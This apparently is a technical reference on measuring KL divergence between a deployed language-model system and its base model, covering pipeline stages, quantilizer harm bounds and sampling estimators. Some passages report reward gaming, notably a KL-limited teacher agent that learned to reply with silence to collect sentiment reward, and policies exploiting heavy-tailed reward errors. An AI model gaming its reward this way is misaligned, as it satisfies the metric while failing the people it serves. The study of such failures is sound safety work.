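# Estimating the total KL divergence between a deployed language-model system and its base model

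## What end-to-end KL divergence is and why it is wanted

The end-to-end Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a language-model system measures how far the deployed system's outputs have moved from those of its base model. The base model is the language model after pretraining on a large body of text and before any later training. KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, compares two probability distributions, in this case the deployed system's and the base model's distributions over outputs.

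To turn a base model into a deployed system, developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations, often after filtering them, and then apply reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of high-reward outputs. At the time of use, they add sampling settings, such as a temperature that sharpens or flattens the model's word probabilities, and sometimes a selection step that draws several answers and returns one. End-to-end KL measures the combined effect of these changes as a single number, KL(deployed system || base model), computed for complete outputs and averaged over a stated set of prompts.

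### From texts to tokens

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings of symbols from a fixed alphabet. In practice the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model defines a distribution over the texts that could follow. A whole deployed system also defines such a distribution, even if nobody can write down its probabilities, because each answer comes back with some frequency when the same prompt is sent many times.

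Write P for the deployed system and Q for the base model. The log-ratio of an output y is log P(y) minus log Q(y), and the KL divergence is its average over outputs of P:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)], summed over all texts y.

For example, a prompt might have two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the deployed system gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The log-ratio is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for "yes" and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for "no". The divergence is the average of these log-ratios weighted by the deployed system's probabilities, which is 0.368 nats (the nat is the unit when the logarithms are natural). A single log-ratio can be negative, but the divergence never is, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

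*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), a paper on KL as a safety constraint, gives a useful interpretation of this number. Suppose an observer sees an output of the deployed system and wonders which of the two models wrote it. The KL divergence is how much evidence the output gives, on average, that the deployed system wrote it.

Nobody can sum over all texts, but language models write one token at a time, and that gives the sum some structure. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on up to a special end-of-text symbol. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log-ratio of a text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Now hold a prefix fixed (the part of the text already written) and average over the next token alone. The result is the KL divergence between the two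 models' next-token distributions at that prefix. Averaging over prefixes as well gives the token chain rule:

KL(P||Q) = E [ Σₙ KL( P(next token | y₁…yₙ₋₁) || Q(next token | y₁…yₙ₋₁) ) ], with y drawn from P.

The prefixes must be sampled from the deployed system. Suppose the two-answer example continues for one more token, and the models agree exactly after "yes" but differ by another 0.368 nats after "no". The deployed system answers "no" a tenth of the time, so the sequence KL is 0.368 + 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.405 nats. The base model answers "no" half the time, so sampling prefixes from it would give 0.552 nats, which is a different quantity. Estimators can start from either whole-text log-ratios or exact next-token KLs.

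### What a reported figure depends on

KL(P||Q) and KL(Q||P) generally differ. In the yes/no example, the first is 0.368 nats and the second is 0.511 nats. KL(deployed || base) is large when the system assigns high probability to outputs that are very unlikely under the base model, which is why Cohen and colleagues regard it as the safety-conscious direction. KL(base || deployed) is large when the system has stopped producing outputs that the base model would produce. A mismatch in units is easier to fix than one in direction, since one nat is about 1.44 bits, so 0.368 nats is 0.531 bits.

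Dividing by length is a bigger problem, because a per-token average doesn't determine the total for a sequence unless the length is also given. An average of 0.05 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a 100-token answer and 100 nats over a 2,000-token one. Definitions can make it unclear whether the divergence is an average or a total. For example, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on KL penalties in reinforcement learning, writes the divergence as an expectation over the states that the trained policy reaches. Read literally, that is an average per action, whereas the chain rule calls for a sum. Capping outputs at a maximum length, such as 256 tokens, can also lower the total but never raise it, because every expected term in the chain rule is zero or more.

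KL divergence also varies by prompt. Amini and colleagues note that researchers report the average over a corpus of prompts. An average of 10 nats may mean 10 nats on every prompt, or 1,000 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. For agents, the transcript also includes replies from users or tools. If both models face the same environment, those replies have the same probability under each model and cancel in the log-ratio, though the agent's own tokens still depend on them. Cohen and colleagues take the largest KL over everything the agent might observe, whereas end-to-end KL as defined above is an average.

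The choice of reference model can change what a KL figure means. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Amini and colleagues describe it, the reference is typically the model before fine-tuning. That model may already have had training beyond pretraining. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) refers to a "base policy" in its theory, but the responses in its experiments come from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training. Its KL therefore excludes any divergence between that model and its pretrained ancestor.

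The KL divergence can also be infinite, which happens if the system gives positive probability to any text that has probability zero under the base model. Ordinary language models give every token in their vocabulary some probability, so the divergence is finite when text length is capped, though it is sometimes huge. Zeros appear if someone truncates the base model's next-token distribution, or if the deployed system has tokens that the base model lacks. Without a length cap, the sum over all texts can diverge even when no text has probability zero, and Amini and colleagues assume that it does not.

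Cohen and colleagues give an example showing that KL divergence, unlike a distance, does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, while the base model and the deployed system both take it with the same tiny probability. Then KL(deployed || base) is zero and KL(trusted || base) is nearly zero, but KL(deployed || trusted) is infinite. For the same reason, the KLs of successive pipeline stages need not add up to the end-to-end KL.

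### Why anyone wants the number

One use of end-to-end KL divergence is to measure how hard a training process has optimized. Aouad and colleagues treat KL from the reference as a "divergence budget" K and ask how much reward it can yield. In their model, the rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the reference policy chooses responses independently of their rewards. By a standard inequality, t times the expected gain in reward is at most K + t²σ²/2 for any t > 0. Dividing by t and choosing the t that gives the tightest bound shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K). Ten nats can therefore improve the average reward by at most 4.5 standard deviations, and twenty nats by at most 6.3. The gain can stall before reaching this bound if there are too few preference data to identify the good responses.

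The other use is safety. The base model mostly imitates human text, and its behaviour is comparatively familiar. If the deployed system is close to the base model, very bad outputs that are rare under the base model may also be rare under the deployed system. The strength of this argument depends on what "close" means.

It works best for a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a milder alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by some score and picks at random from the top fraction q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines the probabilities: each output above the threshold gets its base probability divided by q, each output below gets zero, and an output that straddles the threshold gets the remaining probability.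 No output is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

Apart from an output that straddles the cutoff, which can only lower the KL slightly, every output the quantilizer returns has the same log-ratio, log(1/q). The KL is the average log-ratio, so it is also log(1/q), which is 2.3 nats for the top tenth and 4.6 nats for the top hundredth.

The safety guarantee follows from the cap on the ratio, P(y) ≤ Q(y)/q for every y. Let c(y) ≥ 0 be the harm done by output y. Then the expected harm Σ P(y)c(y) is at most 1/q times Σ Q(y)c(y). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's article, gives the same figures, at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The bound holds even if nobody knows the harm function. The proof uses only the cap, not the ranking, so it covers any system whose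 maximum log-ratio is at most log(1/q). A weaker condition would not guarantee the same bound, because all the harm might come from the one output whose probability rose the most.

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it offers little protection if the base model is already dangerous. Carey shows that quantilization guarantees nothing if the unstated part of the designer's goal can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. The guarantee also weakens with repetition, since ten independent choices, each from the top tenth, can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times more likely, a log ratio of 23 nats. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that learned from sampled demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem. For a real system, one would have to measure the ratio, because the intended q does not determine it.

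### What a bound on the average allows

Most KL figures are averages, so a system with an average log-ratio of 10 nats may have individual log-ratios far above 10. How likely can an event that is rare under the base model become under the deployed system?

By the data-processing inequality, applying the same procedure to the outputs of two systems cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The chain rule proves this for a procedure f that turns each output y into a label f(y). The pair (y, f(y)) has the same KL as y alone, because y determines the label. That KL also equals the KL between the labels plus the average KL between outputs with the same label. The second term cannot be negative, so the KL between labels is at most the KL between outputs.

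Now let the label record only whether some event happened, for instance whether the output contains working instructions for a weapon. Call the event's probability ε under the base model and p under the deployed system. The inequality becomes

KL(P||Q) ≥ p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)].

The right-hand side equals p log(1/ε), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. That entropy is at most log 2. Dropping the middle term and rearranging gives

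p ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/ε).

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) uses the same yes-or-no reduction to prove a family of such bounds with a free constant c. Setting c = log(1/ε) gives this bound.

For a one-in-a-billion event (ε = 10⁻⁹), log(1/ε) is about 20.72, so a KL of 10 nats allows p up to 10.69/20.72, or about 0.52. The bound is nearly tight here too, since a system that produces the event with probability 0.516 and keeps the base model's relative probabilities for all other outputs has a KL of almost exactly 10 nats. The table compares these figures with what a cap on the maximum log-ratio allows.

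| Nats | p allowed by the formula, average KL | Largest p attainable, average KL | Largest p if no log-ratio exceeds this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

At 10 nats the two kinds of bound differ by a factor of more than 20,000 because KL divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio P(y)/Q(y). Moving probability p onto an event of base probability ε requires only about p log(1/ε) nats, so making the event a thousand times rarer adds just 6.9p nats. Measures that average the ratio without taking its logarithm are stricter, such as the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (P(y)/Q(y) − 1)² under the base model. A 10-nat quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000, and by another of Liu and colleagues' inequalities, p is below 0.005 for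 any system with that value.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* uses the same arithmetic to claim that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward. If enormous errors are not too rare under the base model, log(1/ε) grows more slowly than the size of the error. A policy can then gain a large false reward with almost no KL by putting a very small probability on an enormously overrated output. This problem does not arise under Aouad and colleagues' square-root law because its rewards are normally distributed, which makes large values rare enough to prevent it.

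KL still has advantages over some alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare it with total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability. Under a total variation constraint, the optimal policy raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy, and those may be the actions the constraint was meant to prevent. If the KL divergence from the base policy is finite, the new policy also gives zero probability to any output that has zero probability under the base policy.

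They also tested how much an agent's behavior can change under a small KL budget. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral-8x7B's base model as both the student and the reference, and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. The network's design held the KL for each 256-token episode to 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats the agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Nearly all the KL came from the first few turns. Once the transcript showed a pattern of silence, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL. With 10 nats the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, comparing transcripts, still judged the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' in 85% of pairs, and better than the 20-nat agents' in 89%.

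Cohen and colleagues add that exp(10) is about 22,000, and that surely fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They infer that the agent is more than 10 nats from the human data even while it is within 10 nats of the base model. This inference is loose for the 10-nat agents, because they were silent only part of the time and the event bound weakens as p falls below 1. But the distinction between divergence from the human data and divergence from the base model is right. It limits what even a perfect measurement of end-to-end KL could establish, because the base model is a stand-in for the people who wrote its training text and gives some simple, odd behaviours more probability than they would.

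Cohen and colleagues also lengthened the conversation while keeping the total KL budget fixed. This lowered the KL per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The researchers advise people who fine-tune language models to think in terms of total KL rather than KL per token.

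## A three-stage toy pipeline computed exactly

A pipeline with eight possible outputs is small enough to work out by hand, and it shows why adding the KLs of separate stages does not give the end-to-end KL. The base model answers a single prompt with one of the eight outputs, each with probability 1/8, and a reward ranks them from output 1 (worst) to output 8 (best).

A filter discards outputs 1 to 4 and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, so outputs 5 to 8 get 1/4 each. Reinforcement learning then reweights those four to 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. In deployment, the system uses best-of-n sampling with n = 2, drawing two outputs and returning the one with the higher reward.

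Best-of-2 returns output 7 or worse only if both draws are 7 or worse, which has probability (1/2)² = 16/64. For output 6 or worse the probability is (1/4)² = 4/64, and for output 5 it is (1/8)² = 1/64. Subtracting neighbouring values gives probabilities of 1/64, 3/64, 12/64 and 48/64 for outputs 5, 6, 7 and 8. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the same rule for any n, with nth powers in place of squares, provided that no two outputs have the same reward.

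| Distribution | Outputs 1–4, each | Output 5 | Output 6 | Output 7 | Output 8 | Stage KL | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | – | 0 |
| After the filter | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.173 | 0.866 |
| Better of two draws | 0 | 1/64 | 3/64 | 12/64 | 48/64 | 0.172 | 1.341 |
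| Worse of two draws | 0 | 15/64 | 13/64 | 20/64 | 16/64 | 0.142 | 0.706 |

The last two rows are alternative endings that both start from the reinforcement-learning row. For example, reinforcement learning halves the probability of outputs 5 and 6, leaves output 7 unchanged and doubles output 8. Its stage KL is therefore (1/8 + 1/8) log(1/2) + (1/4) log 1 + (1/2) log 2, which is a quarter of log 2, or 0.173 nats.

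With the better of two draws, the stage KLs sum to 0.693 + 0.173 + 0.172 = 1.038 nats, but the end-to-end KL is 1.341 nats. This violates the triangle inequality, and every KL is finite this time, so the violation does not depend on zero probabilities.

When the system returns the worse of two draws, the sum is 1.009 nats and the true total is 0.706. A triangle inequality would allow this, but it means the sum isn't a lower bound either. Nobody would deliberately return the worse answer, but a selection score that disagrees with the training reward could have the same effect.

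Both errors are 0.303 nats, in opposite directions. This match is specific to drawing two samples, because the better and worse draws together are two ordinary draws from the reinforcement-learning distribution.

### Averaging over the final outputs

There is an exact way to split the total by stage. Call the base model P₀ and the distributions after each stage P₁, P₂ and P₃. For any output y that the final system can return,

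P₃(y)/P₀(y) = [P₁(y)/P₀(y)] × [P₂(y)/P₁(y)] × [P₃(y)/P₂(y)],

because the intermediate probabilities cancel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-ratio to the base model is the sum of the stage log-ratios. Averaging over outputs of P₃ then gives

KL(P₃||P₀) = E [ log(P₁(y)/P₀(y)) + log(P₂(y)/P₁(y)) + log(P₃(y)/P₂(y)) ], with y drawn from P₃.

All three terms use final outputs. A stage KL averages the same log-ratio over the outputs of its own stage, and that is the whole source of the error. For the better of two draws:

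| Stage | Log-ratio, output 5 | Output 6 | Output 7 | Output 8 | Average over the stage's own outputs | Average over final outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.173 | 0.477 |
| Better of two draws | −2.079 | −0.981 | −0.288 | 0.405 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Total | −2.079 | −0.981 | 0.405 | 1.792 | 1.038 | 1.341 |

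Only the reinforcement-learning row changes. Training doubled the probability of output 8, which the trained model produces half the time and the final system returns three quarters of the time. This raises the stage's average log-ratio from 0.173 to 0.477. With the worse of two draws, the average becomes −0.130, because selection mostly returns outputs that training had made less likely or left alone.

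In general, the error from an earlier stage is that stage's log-ratio averaged over the final outputs, minus the same log-ratio averaged over the stage's own outputs. For the stage just before the last, this equals the covariance, under P₂, between log(P₂/P₁) and the weight P₃/P₂ that the last stage gives each output. The sum of stage KLs is too low if later stages tend to raise the probability of the same outputs as earlier stages, and too high if they tend to lower it. Developers usually train and select for similar things, so the sum is more likely to be too low, though this isn't guaranteed.

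Training logs of stage KLs can't be corrected afterwards by arithmetic, since they hold averages over the wrong outputs. Somebody has to score final outputs again. This needs fewer models than it might seem: if the final system's own probabilities are available, the intermediate checkpoints cancel and only the two ends matter. Selection steps are awkward because no network reports the probability of a selected answer. In that case one can split the total at the last model whose probabilities are known:

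KL(P₃||P₀) = KL(P₃||P₂) + E [ log(P₂(y)/P₀(y)) ], with y drawn from P₃.

In the example this is 0.172 + 1.170, which comes to 1.341 when the terms are added before rounding. The 1.170 comes from scoring selected answers under the reinforcement-learning model and the base model. Scoring unselected samples from the reinforcement-learning model would instead give 0.866, the divergence from the base model for a system without the selection step.

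Splitting the end-to-end log-ratio by stage requires that all stages use the same prompts and that every intermediate model give some probability to whatever the final system returns. If fine-tuning brought back an output that an earlier filter had removed entirely, one stage's log-ratio would be plus infinity and another's minus infinity, so their sum would be undefined even though the end-to-end log-ratio was finite.

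### Why the filter causes no trouble

The filter contributes 0.693 in both columns of averages because, like a quantilizer, it gives every output it keeps the same log-ratio. That log-ratio is log(1/a), where a is the acceptance rate, the share of samples the filter keeps (here 1/2). For an exact filter of this kind, then, the stage KL can simply go into the total. (A model trained on filtered data only approximates the filtered distribution, so the rule is less tidy there.)

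*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives the general version. Rényi divergences are indexed by a number called the order. Order 1 is KL divergence, order infinity is the maximum log-ratio, and the divergence never decreases as the order increases. For a filtered distribution, the divergence is log(1/a) at every order.

They also prove a Pythagorean inequality, which in some cases puts the total at or above the sum. In a convex set of distributions, let P* be the member with the smallest KL from the base model Q. Any other member P then satisfies KL(P||Q) ≥ KL(P||P*) + KL(P*||Q). The distributions that use only outputs 5 to 8 form such a set, and the filtered base model is its closest member to Q. Because the filter's log-ratio is constant, the inequality becomes an equality, which is why 0.693 + 0.173 gives exactly the 0.866 in the table. In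 the toy pipeline, the sum of the stage KLs equals the total through the first two stages and differs from it only after the third.

### How wrong the sum can be

The error can be much larger than 0.303 nats, and it has no upper limit. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) simplify a model of room temperature in two steps. The KLs of the steps are 0.22 and 0.39, which sum to 0.61, but the KL between the first model and the last is 1.52. They also construct cases in which both step KLs are arbitrarily small and the total is arbitrarily large.

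Rare behaviours produce the same effect in a language-model pipeline. Suppose the base model shows some behaviour once in 10¹² outputs, and reinforcement learning raises this to one in a thousand but changes nothing else. The KL for this stage is only 0.020 nats, because the trained model still rarely shows the behaviour. Now add best-of-100 with a scorer that ranks this behaviour highest and scores all other outputs equally. The behaviour then appears in 9.5% of answers, and the KL for this stage is 0.344 nats. The two stages sum to 0.364 nats, but the end-to-end KL is 2.316. Nearly all the difference comes from the training stage's log-ratio of 20.7 on the rare behaviour, which is weighted by 0.001 in the stage KL and by 0.095 in the end-to-end KL.

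Smoother changes, such as shifting the mean of a normal distribution, have less extreme effects. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) derives a KL of μ²/(2σ²) between two normal distributions with the same variance σ² and means that differ by μ. Shifting the mean by σ therefore gives a KL of half a nat. A second equal shift in the same direction brings the total to two nats, double the sum of the KLs for the two steps. If the second shift reverses the first, the total is zero. For shifts in one direction, the square roots of the KLs add.

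In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) assumed that this square-root rule holds across repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They did so because, without a KL penalty, the KL from their starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They presented the assumption as a simplification and asked for further tests.

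In the toy pipeline, starting from the filtered distribution so that the filter doesn't interfere, the square-root rule predicts 0.690 nats for reinforcement learning followed by the better of two draws. The true figure is 0.648, much closer to that prediction than to the plain sum, 0.345. With the worse of two draws, the rule predicts 0.630, but the true figure is 0.012. For the rare-behaviour example, it predicts only 0.529, less than a quarter of the real total. So the rule is a reasonable guess when successive stages shift the distribution in the same direction by modest amounts, and a poor one otherwise. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2026) studies a relaxed triangle inequality that holds between normal distributions, but distributions over texts are nothing like normal.

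KL also accumulates in real training runs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) trains a 410-million-parameter model through four rounds of preference collection, reward-model training and reinforcement learning. When each round began from the previous round's policy, later rounds started at a much larger KL from the original fine-tuned model. This did not happen when each round restarted from the original model, because the discarded policies were no longer part of the chain. The paper also tests starting each round from a blend of earlier policies' weights, with the KL penalty measured against that round's starting point. A small penalty in such a run is weak evidence that the policy is close to the original model, and even weaker evidence that it is close to the pretrained one.

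The reliable alternative is to measure from the starting model after every stage. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports such figures for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained in turn on an arithmetic game, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no questions. With evolution strategies, which improves a model by trying random changes to its weights, KL from the starting model on the chemistry task went from 0.132 to 0.755 to 2.541 and then down to 2.013. The drop is well within the noise, as the last two figures have standard deviations of 2.390 and 1.781 over three runs. But cumulative KL really can fall, as it does in the toy pipeline, where taking the worse of two draws lowers it from 0.866 to 0.706. Subtracting successive cumulative figures therefore doesn't recover the stage KLs. For that step it would give about −0.16, but the stage KL is 0.142.

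In the same measurements, the KL depended heavily on the prompts. After the chemistry stage, it was 2.541 on the chemistry task and 0.250 on the mathematics task. Adding stage KLs that different teams measured on different prompts would therefore introduce another error besides the one in the toy example. The starting model is also the same instruction-tuned model that Aouad and colleagues used, not a pretrained base.

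### Maximum log-ratios add

The sum of the stages' maximum log-ratios is a guaranteed upper bound on the maximum log-ratio of the whole pipeline. The total log-ratio of any output is the sum of its stage log-ratios, and each of these is at most the maximum for its stage. This holds for every output, so it doesn't matter which stage's outputs are sampled. The sum also bounds the end-to-end KL, because the KL is an average of total log-ratios and an average can't exceed the maximum.

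For some stages the maximum is known in advance. A filter contributes log(1/acceptance rate), where the rate is for samples from the previous stage on the same prompt. Best-of-n contributes at most log n, because the system can return an output only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the probability of that is at most n times the output's probability in a single draw. This argument doesn't depend on the reward, so the bound holds for any rule for choosing among n independent samples, including taking the worse of two draws. The bound also agrees with *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), whose bounds on the Rényi divergences of best-of-n approach log n as the order goes to infinity.

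In the toy pipeline, the filter contributes log 2, reinforcement learning contributes log 2 (output 8 went from 1/4 to 1/2), and best-of-2 contributes at most log 2. The bound is therefore log 8, or 2.08 nats. The actual maximum is log 6, or 1.79 nats, reached at output 8, whose probability went from 1/8 to 3/4. It falls short of the bound because best-of-2 raised output 8's probability from 1/2 to 3/4, a factor of only 1.5, and doubling it would have made the output certain. Replacing best-of-2 with a filter that kept only output 8 would reach the bound, because the filter would also have an acceptance rate of 1/2 and the final probability would be 1, eight times the base probability.

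With the worse of two draws, the bound is still 2.08, but the actual maximum is log 2.5, or 0.92. The stages raise the probabilities of different outputs, and a sum of maxima doesn't account for one stage undoing another.

The bound extends the quantilizer's harm guarantee to a whole pipeline. The filter in the example is a quantilizer with q = 1/2, so its term in the bound is the logarithm of Carey's cap, 1/q. The cap for all three stages together is eight, so expected harm is at most eight times the base model's, and in fact at most six times.

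To bound only the KL, a mixed version is tighter. For Rényi orders above 1, *Renyi Differential Privacy* bounds the divergence of a two-part chain by the divergence of the later part plus the maximum log-ratio of the earlier part. The KL case follows directly from the split at P₂. In the example, the last stage's KL is 0.172 nats and the maximum log-ratio before it is log 4, so the bound is 1.558 nats, while the true KL is 1.341 nats.

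Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to bound because it has no equivalent of the log n bound. Beirami and colleagues give the optimum of KL-penalized training, which multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. The maximum log-ratio at this optimum is at most the range of the reward divided by β. With the β of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, a reward range of 1 would permit 10,000 nats, and even that limit may not hold for a trained model, which need not match the optimum. Sampling gives only a lower bound on the maximum, because the output with the largest log-ratio may never be drawn.

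The reverse divergence, KL(base || deployed), is infinite from the filter onward because the base model gives half its probability to outputs that the filtered system never produces. *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) proves that the largest absolute log-ratio, which counts both rises and falls in probability, is a metric, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. It is also infinite after a filter, so only the one-sided maximum, which counts only rises, gives a usable bound for pipelines with a filter.

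## A GPT-2 sentiment model: the sampling estimators compared

For a real language model, researchers have to estimate the KL divergence from samples. The best-studied test case uses a small model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Amini and colleagues took a version already fine-tuned on film reviews from IMDb and trained it further to write positive reviews.

The researchers tuned the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The review model generated four continuations for each prompt, which make six pairs, and a sentiment classifier identified the more positive text in each pair. The researchers then used the first two to eight tokens of each of 512 evaluation-set reviews as a prompt and sampled 4,000 continuations per prompt from the tuned model.

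In this section P is the tuned model and Q is the review model it started from, not the original GPT-2, so the KL is a stage KL for the preference training alone. The end-to-end KL would also require scoring the same continuations under the original GPT-2, which is easy because its weights are public. The choice of Q doesn't matter much for comparing estimators, except that the original GPT-2 would probably be further from P, and distance affects which estimators work.

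### k1, k2 and k3

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, considers the case where one can compute P(y) and Q(y) for any sampled output but can't sum over all outputs. Write L for the log-ratio, log P(y) − log Q(y), and r for the inverse ratio Q(y)/P(y), so that L = −log r. (Schulman's own letters are the other way round, with samples from q.) With y drawn from P, the three estimators are

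k1 = L

k2 = L²/2

k3 = (r − 1) + L

and in each case one averages over the samples. The plain Monte Carlo estimator is k1. It is unbiased by definition, because the KL is the average of L, but a single value can be negative and so can the average of a small sample.

Schulman's k2 is never negative. When P and Q are close, its mean agrees with the KL up to second order in the difference between them, so its bias is tiny. When they are further apart, its mean can differ substantially from the KL. The mean is half the sum of KL² and the variance of L, which is at least KL²/2, so k2 overestimates any KL above 2 nats on average.

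The third estimator, k3, adds to k1 a control variate, r − 1, which is a term whose average is known to be zero. Under P, the average of r = Q(y)/P(y) is the sum of Q(y) over all outputs, which is 1, so adding r − 1 doesn't change the mean. The hope is that r − 1 is low when L is high, so that the two partly cancel. k3 is also never negative, because log r is never more than r − 1.

The yes/no example from the start of this reference shows each of these points in one line of arithmetic. P gives "yes" probability 0.9 and "no" 0.1, Q gives each 0.5, and KL(P‖Q) is 0.368 nats.

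| Estimator | Value on "yes" | Value on "no" | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.659 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.337 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.674 |

Here k2 underestimates the KL, so its bias can be positive or negative at small KLs. The k3 estimator is slightly noisier than k1, even though the KL between the models is only a third of a nat.

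k3 did better in Schulman's own test, which used two normal distributions with variance 1, first with means 0.1 apart and then with means 1 apart. The first two rows below are Schulman's results. The third extends the same formulas to a KL of 6.69 nats, roughly that of the GPT-2 model.

| True KL | k1: sd ÷ KL | k2: bias ÷ KL | k2: sd ÷ KL | k3: sd ÷ KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
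| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| 6.69 | 0.55 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 120 |

On the first two rows Schulman concluded that k3 appears to be strictly better than k2, and it beats k1 as well. On the third row k3 is useless. For these distributions, with K for the KL, the variance of k1 is 2K and the variance of k3 is exp(2K) − 1 − 2K. The two are equal at about 0.63 nats, and above that k1 has the lower variance, by a margin that grows exponentially. The objection that k1 can be negative also weakens as the KL grows, since almost half of all single samples are negative at 0.005 nats but only about 3% are at 6.69 nats.

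### Why the ratio Q/P misbehaves on long texts

The trouble comes entirely from r, which is the product of a text's token ratios, whereas L is a sum. A product of many moderate terms can vary far more widely than a sum of them.

A bound that doesn't need normal distributions makes this precise. The average of r² under P is Σ Q(y)²/P(y), which is the same as the average of Q(y)/P(y) under Q. An average of a ratio is at least the exponential of the average of its logarithm, and that average is KL(Q||P). So

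variance of r ≥ exp(KL(Q||P)) − 1.

If the reverse divergence KL(Q||P) grows by 0.05 nats per token, the variance of r is at least 147 after 100 tokens and at least 5 × 10²¹ after 1,000. If the token log-ratios were independent, the variance of L would grow only in proportion to length.

In the film-review case, negative reviews make the estimate unstable. The tuned model seldom writes them but the review model often does, so Q(y)/P(y) can be enormous when the tuned model does write one. Amini and colleagues found this instability, and it was worst on neutral prompts and on prompts that already sounded negative.

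Heavy tails also make k3 look biased, because hardly any single batch gives the right value even though the average over batches is correct. In the normal example at 6.69 nats, half of the average of r comes from outputs that P produces about once in 8,000 draws. A batch of 4,000 has a 60% chance of containing none of them, in which case the average of r − 1 is well below zero and k3 is too low. When a batch does contain one, the estimate can be far too high.

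One fix is to apply k3 to each token separately and add up the results. Each token's r − 1 still averages to zero given the prefix, so the total is still unbiased, and the ratios are never multiplied together. The GPT-2 experiments below used the whole-text ratio instead, and they cover only the estimators' values, not their gradients. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that an estimator with an unbiased value can still have a biased gradient when used as a training loss.

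### The Rao-Blackwellized estimator

Amini and colleagues proposed a different way to cut the noise in k1. Write ℓₙ for the log-ratio of the nth token given the text before it, so that

k1 = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N,

where token N is the end-of-text symbol. Each ℓₙ depends on two random things, the prefix and the token that happened to come next. But once the prefix is fixed, both models supply a full table of next-token probabilities, so there's no need to rely on the one token that was drawn. One can average ℓₙ over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by P. That average is the next-token KL at the prefix. Call it dₙ. The new estimator is

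RB = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N.

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator is unbiased by the token chain rule, and it is never negative because every dₙ is a KL divergence. Its name comes from the Rao–Blackwell theorem, which implies that replacing a random quantity by its average given some other information can't raise its variance.

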